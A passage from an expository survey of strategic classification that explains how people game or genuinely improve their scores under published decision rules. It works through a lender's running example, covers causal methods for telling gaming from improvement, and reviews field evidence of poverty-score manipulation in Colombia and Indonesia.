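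Once a lottery stops all gaming, the lender sees true scores and could do better by dropping the lottery and approving everyone above 60. If applicants expect that, they will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg prove that any lottery that beats the best fixed rule on accuracy gives the institution this incentive to abandon it. A lottery may also be illegal if lenders must treat identical applicants identically.

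Their solution is to make the score itself noisy. Test results vary with sleep and luck, so a fixed pass mark already gives people near it a chance of passing, and cramming improves that chance without guaranteeing a pass. In the two-score example, a test that accidentally puts half of the low scorers in the high group also gives 75% accuracy, but with a fixed rule. A regulator can create this noise by restricting what information institutions may see, which is easier to enforce than a promise to keep randomizing decisions.

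### Applicants who miss the target

Even when the rule is public and fixed, people may respond to it imperfectly. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) first consider what the population would look like if everyone best-responded exactly. With a threshold of 80, nobody would score between 60 and 80, and there would be a spike at exactly 80 containing a fifth of all applicants. Giving people different costs changes who moves but not where they move to, so the spike remains. If people only approximately optimise, the spike spreads out, but there is still a gap below the threshold, because in that model nobody raises their score without reaching the threshold.

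Credit scores in a 2003 US dataset show no such spike. The distribution was smooth across the whole range, although lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for prime-rate loans at the time. Yelp restaurant ratings, which the site rounds to the nearest half star, showed no significant jump at the rounding points either. The credit evidence is weaker than it sounds, because lenders also use other information and different cut-offs, which would blur any spike. Jagadeesan and colleagues also point to a field experiment in Kenya, in which people who had the exact formula tended to move in the right direction, but with a lot of scatter.

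In the noisy-response model, each applicant best-responds to $\theta + \xi$ instead of the true threshold $\theta$, where $\xi$ is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Some applicants overshoot and others stop short, but none spends more than approval is worth. This removes the spike at the threshold and the gap just below it that appear when everyone responds to $\theta$ exactly.

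Aiming at the wrong score can change which threshold is best. Suppose half of the lender's applicants aim five points too low and half aim five points too high. With a threshold of 80, the first half gain nothing by raising their scores, so the lender refuses all of their sound borrowers who start below 80. Those in the second half can reach the threshold only if they start at 65 or above, so the lender also refuses their sound borrowers who start between 60 and 65. The error is 12.5%, compared with 7.5% for any threshold from 60 to 75.

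The choice also matters to sound borrowers. Milli, Miller and colleagues, in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), introduced a measure called social burden, which is the average cost that a qualified person would have to pay to be sure of approval:

$$\mathrm{burden}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' :\, f(x')=1} c(x,x') \;\Big|\; y=1\Big].$$

In the lender's example with a threshold of 80, half of the qualified people already have 80 or more, so their cost is zero. The other half have an average cost of 0.50, so the social burden is 0.25. With a threshold of 60, the social burden is zero.

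Jagadeesan and colleagues compare the exact model with every alternative in which people never spend more than approval is worth and a lower threshold never hurts anyone's chances. Under mild conditions, and with a single score, the exact model always recommends the highest threshold of these models, and therefore the highest social burden. They argue that an institution choosing between plausible models shouldn't pick the one that does qualified people the most harm. That is a moral argument, and a lender would want to know which model is true before acting on it, because a low threshold lets in bad borrowers if applicants can aim accurately for the threshold. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest estimating the single number $\sigma$ in advance by asking a random sample of people what they think the rule is, and they prove a bound on how much accuracy the lender loses if the estimate is off.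 In their simulations, the best threshold and the social burden both fell as $\sigma$ rose.

### Applicants who affect each other

So far, each applicant's cost has not depended on what the others did. In *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024) return to the example of parents who buy books to impress an admissions office. If every parent does it, books are no longer cheap. Likewise, if a few students claim to be top of the class, nobody notices, but if dozens do, the university starts checking.

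In the lender's example, suppose a point costs 0.025 when nobody else is climbing, plus 0.00125 for every 1% of applicants who climb. A lender who tested this on one person would conclude that people can climb 40 points, and would publish a threshold of 100. But the cost rises as more people climb, and it settles at 0.05 per point with 20% of applicants climbing. Nobody can then climb more than 20 points, so a threshold of 100 refuses every sound borrower between 60 and 80. The right threshold is still 80, and the lender could find it only by observing many applicants at once.

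Hossain and colleagues model manipulation as a game between applicants. Each person's payoff is the benefit of a better score, minus their own cost and the harm that everyone else's manipulation does to them. An equilibrium is a set of choices that nobody would want to change alone. If there were several, the institution wouldn't know which one to plan for. Hossain and colleagues prove that there is only one, and that a computer can find it efficiently, if the cost is squared distance, the harm is a smooth convex function, and any two applicants harm each other equally. Under these conditions, the institution can learn a good rule from samples even when the number of applicants varies. But it must know the harm function as well as the cost, and a lender may not know even the cost. The equal-harm condition is also doubtful when one applicant is rich enough to bid up prices and another is not.

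Applicants may also copy one another. *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2026) models users and institutions who don't know anyone's exact rule or plan and tend to imitate peers who are doing better. Institutions choose between a moderate and a high threshold, and users choose whether to fake, make an honest effort or do nothing. Situations that are bad for users became more common when there were fewer institutions, though the effect didn't grow steadily. The effect could persist even when moderate institutions caught every fake. The game is stylised and has two thresholds, but the result suggests that a lender's best rule depends on how many other lenders there are.

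### Unequal costs

Now suppose some applicants belong to a second group for whom each point costs 0.10, perhaps because they can't afford a credit adviser. Their true scores have the same distribution as the first group's, and repayment depends on true score in the same way. They can raise their scores by only 10 points, so a threshold of 80 excludes those with true scores between 60 and 70, a quarter of the group's qualified members.

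| Threshold | Cost per point | Wrong decisions in the group | Qualified people refused | Social burden | Spent per qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 | 0% | none | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.10 | 10% | a quarter | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 70 | 0.05 | 10% | none | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 70 | 0.10 | 0% | none | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The last two columns differ when people give up. Social burden includes what refused people would have had to pay, even if it was more than the loan was worth to them. Braverman and Garg prefer to count only what qualified people actually spend, which they call the cost of strategy. At a threshold of 80, the high-cost group spends half as much as the other group, but only because a quarter of its qualified members don't try. Social burden therefore seems the better measure here of who is worse off.

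If the lender must use one threshold for everyone, the best choice depends on which group is larger. When the low-cost group is the majority, the lender picks 80 and all the mistakes are in the high-cost group. When the high-cost group is the majority, the lender picks 70 and all the mistakes are in the low-cost group. Braverman and Garg prove a similar result for scores that follow a bell curve. If the two groups' costs differ, but not by too much, the best single threshold is less accurate for the minority, whether its costs are higher or lower. The group with less accurate decisions isn't always treated worse. At a threshold of 70, the mistakes in the low-cost group are loans to people who will default.

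With separate thresholds of 80 for the low-cost group and 70 for the high-cost group, the lender would make no mistakes in either group, and qualified people in the high-cost group would spend less than those in the low-cost group. High costs would then be an advantage, because the lender wouldn't need to raise the threshold as much. But anti-discrimination law may forbid separate thresholds, or the lender may not know who belongs to which group.

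Subsidising the high-cost group can backfire. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2019) established this, and Braverman and Garg summarise the result as saying that a subsidy sometimes leaves the disadvantaged group worse off. In the lender's example, this can happen when the high-cost group makes up 60% of applicants, so that the lender uses a threshold of 70. Suppose a charity halves the group's cost to 0.05 per point. Everyone can now climb 20 points, so the lender raises the threshold to 80, and its error falls from 4% to zero. The subsidised group's qualified members were all getting loans already, but they now spend an average of 0.25 each instead of 0.125. Qualified people in the other group also spend more. If the high-cost group had been the minority, the threshold would already have been 80, and the same subsidy would have won loans for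 the quarter of its qualified members whom the lender had been refusing.

Noise can help here too. Braverman and Garg show, for the same bell-curve example, that if scores are noisy enough, nobody in either group gains by moving. The difference in costs then no longer matters, and the best single threshold is equally accurate for both groups. For some costs, the lender's overall accuracy is also higher than it would be without the noise.

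### Whether to publish fairness rules

Institutions often add a fairness constraint to the rule, such as demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates across groups. Applicants can respond to the constraint as well as to the threshold. Estornell and colleagues showed in 2023 that, after people respond, a classifier trained to satisfy such a constraint can have a larger gap between groups than a classifier trained without one. In *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026), Lv, Zheng and colleagues prove that, in their model, hiding the constraint leads the institution to accept fewer qualified people and both groups to spend more on badly aimed changes.

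One proposal is for the institution to publish a list of possible constraints without revealing which one applies. Applicants apply repeatedly and update their beliefs about which constraint is in force after each decision. In simulations on three real datasets and one artificial one, with up to 40 rounds, the gap between groups was smaller than under full disclosure, and the institution accepted more qualified people than under secrecy.

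It isn't clear how long the first advantage would last. Lv and colleagues also prove that applicants' beliefs converge on the true constraint, and an applicant who has worked out the rule is in the same position as one who was told it. The advantage also seems to shrink in their comparison of four learning rates, where the gap in acceptance rates under the slowest rose from 0.170 after five rounds to 0.188 after forty. Few people apply for the same loan forty times, so in practice the partial secrecy might last longer, but then the learning that was supposed to help qualified applicants would be slower too.

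Fairness constraints can also change what kind of effort people make. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, let applicants choose between manipulation and a more costly improvement that makes them qualified. In their model, a firm that imposes a fairness constraint without anticipating people's responses can weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve, even when both groups face the same costs and differ only in their past qualification rates. In their simulations, based on US credit-score statistics, a firm that anticipated the responses could meet the same constraint without weakening that incentive.

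## Telling gaming from genuine improvement

The threshold of 80 was the lender's best response to gaming because raising a score did not change an applicant's ability to repay. But some ways of raising a score, such as paying off expensive debt, also make the next loan easier to repay.

A feature is causal if changing it changes the label, and a proxy if it is correlated with the label but doesn't affect it. A person's debt is plausibly a causal feature for repayment. The number of books in a household, from the school-admissions example of Hardt and colleagues, is a proxy for success at school if buying books that nobody reads doesn't help a child do better there. An action is improvement if it changes a causal feature in a way that makes the label better, and gaming if it changes only proxies. Before anyone responds to a rule, both kinds of feature can predict the label equally well, so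 the lender can't tell from old loans which is which.

### When the effort is real

Suppose a point still costs 0.05, so nobody raises their score by more than 20 points, but the only way to raise it is to pay off debt, and an applicant's ability to repay a loan rises with the score. Anyone who reaches 60 will now repay.

| Published threshold | Who climbs | Wrong decisions if climbing is gaming | Wrong decisions if climbing is real | Applicants who would repay, if climbing is real |
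|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40–60 | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| 70 | 50–70 | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 80 | 60–80 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

With a threshold of 60, a fifth of all applicants become people who repay. With a threshold of 80, applicants who score between 40 and 60 have no reason to pay off debt, so the only people who do are those who would have repaid the loan anyway. Both rules have an error rate of zero, so a lender who looks only at accuracy can't tell them apart. A lender who earns money on each good loan can see the difference, because a threshold of 60 produces 60 good loans per hundred applicants and a threshold of 80 produces 40. The threshold of 80 is therefore the worst of the three when applicants really improve, although it is the best against gaming.

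### Effort spread over several activities

People can usually choose between useful and useless effort, and the rule influences which they choose. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) model each person as dividing a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The institution sees only the resulting features and chooses how to score them.

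In their classroom example, a teacher sees a test mark and a homework mark. A student can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. An hour of study adds 2 marks to the test and 2 to the homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. (Their model allows diminishing returns, which this arithmetic ignores.) If only the test counts, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the grade and an hour of study adds 2. If the test and homework each count for half, an hour of study still adds 2, because it raises both marks, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying is the best use of time whenever the test's share of the grade is between one third and two thirds.

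If cheating and copying each added 5 marks an hour, no weighting would work. The student could replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and have 12 minutes left to get more. The general condition measures how little time such a substitute takes. Write $\alpha_{ji}$ for what an hour of activity $j$ adds to feature $i$, and define

$$\kappa_j = \min_{y \ge 0} \sum_k y_k \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k \alpha_{ki}\, y_k \ge \alpha_{ji} \ \text{ for every feature } i.$$

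This is the shortest time, spread over any activities, that matches an hour of activity $j$ on every feature. It is never more than 1, since an hour of $j$ matches itself. If it is less than 1, no rule that rewards higher marks can get people to do $j$. This happens in the second version of the classroom, where it is 0.8. If it equals 1, a rule that uses some weighted sum of the features can get people to spend all their effort on $j$.

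Weighted sums suffice because of linear programming duality. The dual of finding the shortest substitute is choosing feature weights so that an hour of $j$ adds as much as possible to the score while no activity adds more than 1 an hour. The two problems have the same optimal value. When no substitute takes less than an hour, there are therefore weights under which $j$ adds 1 an hour and nothing adds more, and the institution can use them. When a shorter substitute exists, a more elaborate rule doesn't help, because the substitute gives at least as much of every feature and leaves time to spare. Kleinberg and Raghavan extend the argument to mixtures of activities. If a rule can induce one mixture, then for any other mixture of some or all of those activities, there is a rule that induces it.

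The institution needs to know a lot to use this result, including how quickly cheating raises a score. The result also applies to scores where an extra mark always helps, whereas a borrower gains nothing by exceeding a lender's threshold. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) comes closer to the lender's case by modelling people who put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability, and who may not fully understand the rule or how the features affect each other. In the classroom example, misunderstanding the rule can lead a student to cheat. Suppose the test and the homework each count for half, so that studying earns the most marks, but a student believes that the test counts for three quarters. The student expects 2.25 marks from an hour of cheating and 2 from an hour of study, and cheats.

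### Why old data cannot identify improvement

An institution that wants to encourage improvement has to know which activities improve the label. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, rewarding it will raise applicants' skill. But if better engineers contribute more without learning from it, the reward will increase contributions and leave skill unchanged. The company would see the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

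They define the improvement that a rule $f$ brings about as the average label after people respond to it, minus the average label before:

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y \text{ after responding to } f\,] - \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y\,].$$

Their main theorem shows that finding a rule with $I(f) > 0$ is at least as hard as finding out what causes what. Suppose a procedure took past data and a cost function, returned a rule that brings about improvement whenever one exists, and otherwise reported failure. Suppose also that we know one of two quantities, A and B, causes the other, but not which. Treat B as the label, and choose a cost function that lets people change A freely and nothing else. If A causes B, some rule will raise B by getting people to change A. If B causes A, no rule will, because changing A doesn't affect B. The procedure's answer therefore shows which causes which, and repeating this for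 each linked pair gives the direction of every arrow in a causal diagram. Past data alone generally can't determine those directions, so no procedure that uses only past data can always find a rule that brings about improvement when one exists.

The proof assumes that people can raise the average value of an effect by changing its cause. This assumption can fail, for example when the cause only makes the effect more variable.

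Miller and colleagues say that their theorems are "not hardness results per se". A lender who already knows from experiments or accounting that less debt makes people more likely to repay can design a rule around that knowledge. The theorem also allows for good rules that use only proxies. In one of their examples, the rule rewards only a proxy, but changing the proxy and the cause together is easier than changing the proxy alone, so people change both and the label improves. Similarly, a higher exam mark doesn't cause understanding, but if studying is the easiest way to get one, the exam makes people study. If someone sells the answers, the same exam leads to gaming. So whether a rule encourages gaming depends on how hard each action is as well as on which features are causal.

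Some cost functions also build in causal knowledge. Several models, including that of Braverman and Garg, assume that an action has a cost only if it makes a person more qualified, and that the cost rises with the size of the improvement. Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such a cost function from data requires knowing what causes what.

### Finding causes by watching people respond

A published rule is also an experiment, because it changes what people do, and the institution can then see what happens to their outcomes. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) uses this to get around the theorem of Miller and colleagues. In its example, an insurer pricing car insurance can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how carefully they drive. Only careful driving and the licence prevent accidents. The licence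 helps because people who ride understand what motorcyclists will do. Buying a new car makes people drive more carefully, to protect it. Learning to ride a motorcycle earns people the licence but also makes them more reckless, which raises their accident risk overall. Minivan drivers tend to be careful already, because many are parents.

The insurer might have any of three goals, and each calls for a different rule.

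| Goal | What the rule rewards | What goes wrong for the other goals |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer accidents | Owning a car | Customers who already had a car get a discount without driving any better, so predictions get worse |
| Accurate predictions | Driving a minivan | People who buy one for the discount drive no more safely |
| Correct causal weights | Having a motorcycle licence | People who get one for the discount have more accidents |

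To reduce accidents, Shavit and colleagues would have the insurer first record the average outcome with no rule. The insurer then publishes a rule that rewards only one visible feature, records the average outcome again, and repeats this for each feature. The changes in the average outcome, scaled to a fixed total size, are the weights of the best rule. The insurer never has to observe how carefully anyone drives. The method relies on their assumption that the burden of effort rises with its square. People's responses are then proportional to the weights, so the effects of rewarding different features add up. With the numbers in their example, rewarding car ownership improves the outcome by 2 units, rewarding minivans does not change it, and rewarding a motorcycle licence worsens it by 1 unit. The best rule therefore rewards car ownership and penalises the licence, even though the licence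 itself prevents accidents.

The other two goals are harder. Shavit and colleagues' method for accurate predictions needs a starting rule that overestimates how much people's responses change the outcome. Their method for finding causal weights needs every cause to be visible, and in that case one rule achieves all three goals. Testing also makes decisions less accurate while it lasts, and each round must wait for outcomes, so they recommend it where outcomes come quickly. Testing is harder still for a lender, which learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, while an insurer learns about the accidents of all its customers.

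Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, show that an institution can learn which features cause an outcome without separate tests, by periodically refitting its rule to new data. Suppose a university finds that both school grades and the make of the parents' car predict success, and gives weight to both. Families start renting expensive cars for the visit day. The car then predicts success less well, so the next refit gives it less weight. Students also work harder at school, and grades keep their weight because this work does help them at university.

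This only works for features that people change. Bechavod and colleagues give an example with two features, where the second affects the outcome twice as much as the first. If the first rule happens to favour the first feature, everyone works on that one. A refit that uses the smallest weights consistent with the data then gives the second feature no weight, so nobody works on it and the institution never learns its value. Their remedy is to break ties between equally good fits by giving large weights to features nobody has tried. For a bank, that would mean rewarding something for a while without evidence that it matters. The changes also have to be real. If students cheat on an exam, their marks rise without any gain in knowledge, so marks will look worthless even if they normally reflect real knowledge.

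Hidden causes make it harder to tell gaming from improvement. A student's family circumstances can affect both test scores and college grades, so the two may move together even if raising a test score doesn't improve college grades. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) solves this with an instrument, which is something that changes the features, affects the outcome only through them, and is unrelated to people's backgrounds. The university's own rule qualifies if the university varies it without regard to who is applying. For example, if putting more weight on school grades raises applicants' school grades by 0.2 points on average and their later college grades by 0.1, then raising school grades by one point raises college grades by half a point. Family circumstances don't distort this estimate because they didn't change when the rule did.

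Harris and colleagues tested this on simulated applicants modelled on records of 1,000 students. In the simulation, school grades affected college grades, but scores on the SAT, the US admissions test, did not. Ordinary regression wrongly estimated that 100 more SAT points raised college grades by about 0.05 points. The instrument method converged to the true effects over 5,000 simulated applicants. They also proved that if a rule uses weights other than the causal ones, two applicants with the same causal features and the same ability to improve them can receive arbitrarily different scores because one is better at changing proxies.

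The method assumes that relationships are linear and that applicants know the rule exactly and respond rationally. Harris and colleagues say institutions should check these assumptions in their own setting before relying on the estimates. The method also fails in the insurance example, where a new car makes people drive more carefully, because the rule affects accidents through something the insurer can't see and so is not a valid instrument.

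### Two ways the data change

*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) examines how real improvement affects accuracy. In the credit-score example, the two kinds of change it separates are changes in how many people have each score and changes in how likely people with a given score are to repay. Gaming causes both. When applicants gamed their way up to the published threshold of 650, the number of people in the 650–699 band rose, and the share of them who repaid fell from 70% to 55%.

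If the climbers instead become like the people already in that band, 70% of them will repay, and a given score will still imply the same chance of repayment. Only the number of people with each score changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. Horowitz and Rosenfeld prove that the change takes this form whenever a rule uses only causal features and the hidden causes of the label are independent of those features. In the example, the error rate with a threshold of 650 would then be 24%, compared with 26% before publication and 30% with gaming.

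A more accurate rule can still produce less improvement. If the lender publishes a threshold of 700 instead of 650, and those who climb to it repay 90% of the time like the people already there, the error rate falls to 22%. But only 620 of the 1,000 applicants would repay, compared with 640 under the lower threshold. Horowitz and Rosenfeld point out more generally that the best rule for one of these goals may not be the best for the other.

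A lender has to estimate how labels will change at scores where it may have little data. One algorithm first learns from old data how the label depends on the features. It then publishes a rule, observes the people who respond, and updates its estimates. It can also encourage people to move to rarely seen combinations of features to learn what labels occur there.

They tested it on card-fraud and spam data, with simulated responses and with labels from a model they had trained. On the card data, a rule that ignored responses was right 66.7% of the time, one that treated every response as gaming was right 78.4% of the time, and theirs was right 87.8% of the time. Their rule also increased the share of people with a good label by about 12 percentage points, while the others increased it by less than 1 point. But it left the people it judged worse off. On a scale from −1 to 1, their average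 benefit minus cost was 0.25 under the rule that ignored responses and −0.65 under the most accurate rule.

Treating every response as gaming can do harm as well as miss opportunities. In the spam experiment, Horowitz and Rosenfeld made one causal feature helpful up to a point and harmful beyond it. The rule built on the assumption that every response is gaming pushed people past that point, and 7.2% of them went from a good label to a bad one. The rule was 84% accurate, below the method's estimate of 91%.

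### Learning a rule when people can improve

If all effort leads to real improvement, the lender needs little data. In the running example, any threshold from 60 to 80 then leads to no errors. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) starts from this observation. The lender can set its threshold at the lowest score among past borrowers who repaid, and it will make no mistakes as long as at least one of them scored between 60 and 80. With 20 random past loans, the chance of that is about 99%. In ordinary learning, a finite sample almost never yields a rule with no errors. With the six old loans from the earlier example, the lender would choose 63 instead of 83 and make no mistakes.

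Attias and colleagues conclude that an institution should approve only profiles it is confident about. People it wrongly refuses can still improve until they qualify, but if it wrongly approves a bad profile, people will move to that profile. In experiments on three real datasets and one artificial one, cautious models often started with more errors, but their error rates dropped quickly as simulated applicants improved, sometimes to zero.

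They count only wrong decisions, however. Making a qualified person work to be approved doesn't count as an error, and neither does rejecting an unqualified person who would have improved if the threshold had been lower. A threshold of 80 therefore rates as well as one of 60, even though it leaves 20 fewer good borrowers per hundred. A lender who wants more good borrowers should set the threshold no higher than its data require.

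Genuine improvement also changes which problems are learnable. In ordinary learning, an institution can learn a good rule from a family of rules exactly when the family has a finite VC dimension, which measures how complicated the patterns its rules can fit are. Attias and colleagues prove that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient when people can improve. For example, it isn't necessary if everyone can reach any profile. The institution then only has to find one good profile and approve nobody else, and everyone will move there, however complicated the family is.

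Their opposite example has profiles on a line from 0 to 1. Profiles between 0.25 and 0.75 are good, except for a single bad point, and people outside that range can move anywhere. The institution's sample will almost certainly miss the bad point. If the institution approves a region that contains it, all the outsiders might move there. This assumes the worst case, in which people who are indifferent between approved profiles choose the bad one. Real people would rarely all do so, so the example shows what can't be guaranteed more than what is likely to happen. The problem can't arise for families in which the overlap of any two rules is also a rule in the family, such as thresholds. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) also studies rules from outside the original family, and cases that arrive one at a time, possibly in an adversarial order.

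In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that improvement is certain. An applicant who moves to a new profile becomes as likely to have a good label as people who had that profile originally. With a single score, they prove that the most accurate threshold lies between the one that is best if nobody responds and the one that is best against gaming. They also show that the rule that is best against gaming is a better substitute for the ideal rule than the one that is best if nobody responds. The credit-score figures are consistent with this, as a threshold of 700 gave fewer errors than 650 when applicants who raised their scores took on the repayment rate of the band they reached.

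Shrivastava and colleagues present it as an advantage that the institution doesn't have to sort features into causes and proxies beforehand. But the model assumes that the link between profile and label stays the same when people change their profiles, so it in effect treats every feature with weight in that link as a cause. If people with more credit cards had repaid more often in the past, a lender using the model would predict that opening another card makes people more likely to repay. Miller and colleagues had already described a fixed function from features to labels as the strongest possible causal assumption.

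### When gaming is cheap and improvement works better

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh model applicants who can either manipulate or improve, with improvement costing more. They assume that both have uncertain effects but that improvement tends to raise the score more. In their analysis, a firm that anticipates people's responses sets stricter thresholds than one that doesn't, and the stricter thresholds encourage unqualified people to improve. This seems to contradict the running example, in which a higher threshold led to less improvement.

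Adding a second option to the running example shows why it doesn't. Suppose gaming raises a score by up to 10 points at a cost of 0.2, while improvement raises it by up to 30 points at a cost of 0.6 and makes the person someone who will repay. To keep the arithmetic simple, these effects are certain. Under a threshold of 60, people between 50 and 60 game, because it costs less, and then default. Those between 30 and 50 can't reach 60 by gaming, so they improve. The error rate is 10%. Under a threshold of 70, people between 60 and 70 game, but they would have repaid anyway. Those between 40 and 60 have to improve, and the lender makes no mistakes, because nobody who would default can qualify by gaming. Under both thresholds, 60% of applicants end up as people who will repay. A threshold of 80 would be too high, because people between 40 and 50 couldn't reach it even by improving, and only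 half of applicants would end up able to repay.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh stress that the firm sets the stricter threshold only to serve its own interest, and that the improvement is a by-product. The stricter threshold leads people to improve only if improvement is the more effective option. If coaching or fraud could raise scores just as far at a lower cost, nobody would improve.

A single threshold also gives people far below it no reason to improve. In the doctoral thesis *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, Naggita (2026) studies how to set reachable targets that maximize total improvement. In the running example, nobody below 40 improves when the threshold is 60. A second target at 40, with a smaller reward, would lead some of them to improve.

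### Test preparation that teaches some of the subject

Many activities mix gaming with improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of high-stakes tests want the first three, and nobody defends cheating, but reallocation, alignment and coaching are harder to classify. For example, a coach who drills students on past mathematics papers teaches them tricks for that test but also some mathematics.

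Defining improvement by its effect on the label works better than sorting features into two classes, because the effect can be partial. Suppose the running example is a college that admits on a test score, and students need a level of 60 to cope with the course. Suppose also that each point a student gains through preparation adds half a point of real ability, and nobody can gain more than 20 points.

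If the college publishes a cutoff of 60, a student who starts at 50 reaches 60 on the test but only 55 in ability. Everyone who starts between 40 and 60 gets in and then fails, so the error rate is 20%, the same as with pure gaming, even though they all learned something. If the college publishes a cutoff of 70, a student who starts at 50 reaches 70 on the test and 60 in ability. That student can cope, as can everyone else who is admitted, and the share of applicants who can cope rises from 40% to 50%. A cutoff of 80 also produces no errors, but the share stays at 40%.

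In general, if a share $s$ of each point gained is real, the lowest threshold that leads to no errors is

$$80 - 20s,$$

and it leaves $40 + 20s$ percent of applicants able to cope. Pure gaming ($s=0$) and pure improvement ($s=1$) give the thresholds of 80 and 60 from before. The college therefore doesn't have to decide whether preparation counts as gaming. It has to estimate $s$, and a mistake is costly. If it publishes 70 and preparation turns out to teach nothing, 10% of its decisions will be wrong.

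A trial of the kind Shavit and colleagues propose can provide $s$, but old test results can't, because they date from before students prepared for the new threshold. If the college published a threshold of 65 for a year, 15% of applicants would get in and fail if preparation taught nothing, 10% if half of each gain was real, and none if all of it was. The trial has to measure how students cope, not what they report, because in some field studies people's reports changed when the rules did while their behaviour stayed the same.

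Reallocation is harder still to classify, because whether it counts as improvement depends on the label. Suppose a school spends less time on history, which the test leaves out, and more on algebra, which it includes. Students do get better at algebra. If the label is success in an engineering course, this is improvement. If the label is a good general education, the students may have gained nothing or even lost out. Attias and colleagues allow for such trade-offs in their model and compare them to an athlete whose strength training reduces endurance. An institution can measure how preparation affects the label it has chosen, but whether it chose the right label is a separate question. Miller and colleagues note that people who call something gaming are often making a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system.

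## Evidence from welfare, schools and hiring

Most experiments in strategic classification simulate the applicants, so their results hold for people who behave as the model assumes. Real people are harder to study because nobody records their true features. A welfare office has a family's score on file, but not the score the family would have had if nobody had interfered. Researchers have to infer interference from signs such as a cluster of scores on the favourable side of a cutoff, or reported possessions that don't match what shops sold.

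### Poverty scores in Colombia

In the early 1990s Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who could get social benefits. Interviewers went door to door asking about housing, utilities, schooling, family members and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance, and after 2002 for a wider range of programmes. Gaming the score therefore meant lowering it. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

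Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003. Some time after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, the number of people at each score drops sharply just above 47, and the drop grew in later years. The earlier records have no clear break there.

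Families could manipulate their score by hiding possessions, and there were stories of households borrowing children for the interview. Interviewers and data-entry staff could change answers, and a politician could tell them to. Camacho and Conover recomputed each score from the recorded answers and found that it usually matched the score on file, so most of the manipulation must have been in the answers rather than in the calculation. They then looked for families whose answers were almost identical to those of other families in the same municipality and month. Neighbours copying from each other could hardly explain the records of one municipality, which recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data-entry person.

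This check flagged about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% had scores below 47, compared with 50% of people in a 1993 national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. In the Stackelberg model, a family that games the score would stop at exactly 47, because going lower takes more effort. Inventing answers takes the same effort whatever the score, which may be why many of the flagged scores are well below the cutoff.

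Camacho and Conover also roughly estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, in a country of about 40 million. That would be a third of the number who should have qualified. The 415,000 figure is firmer, but it covers only the crudest method, reusing one set of answers many times.

They checked several innocent explanations for the excess of scores just below 47. They counted all of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the formula itself produces no jump at 47. Colombia's 1999 recession could have made more people poor, but the distribution was smooth when they applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which had no bearing on benefits. Officials might also have become better at finding poor neighbourhoods, but the balance of interviews between poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed roughly constant. A recession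 or better targeting would also shift the whole distribution towards lower scores rather than cut it off at 47.

The motive seems to have been to win votes. The jump at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral election had been closer, but only in the six months before the next election. It was somewhat smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, although other differences between those places could explain this. Local politicians seem to have had the same motive before officials had the formula. Many people then thought that an interview was enough to get benefits, and the number of interviews rose sharply before elections.

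The government began a second census in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. Camacho and Conover cite 2008 work by Bottia and colleagues that documents manipulation by individuals in this census despite the secrecy.

### Televisions in Indonesia

Indonesia has never published the formula it uses to predict which households are poor. To collect the data, officials visit about 25 million households every three or four years and ask about their housing and possessions. Households know the questions and can guess that owning expensive things counts against them. They could respond by lying or by not buying those things.

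To tell these apart, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, worked with the government to randomise part of the 2015 questionnaire across the country's 34 provinces. Households in some provinces had to say whether they owned a flat-screen television, and the rest had to say how many rooms they had. Some provinces also got a question about active SIM cards, while others got one about having a modern toilet. The government did not use the new answers to choose beneficiaries, but households could not know that.

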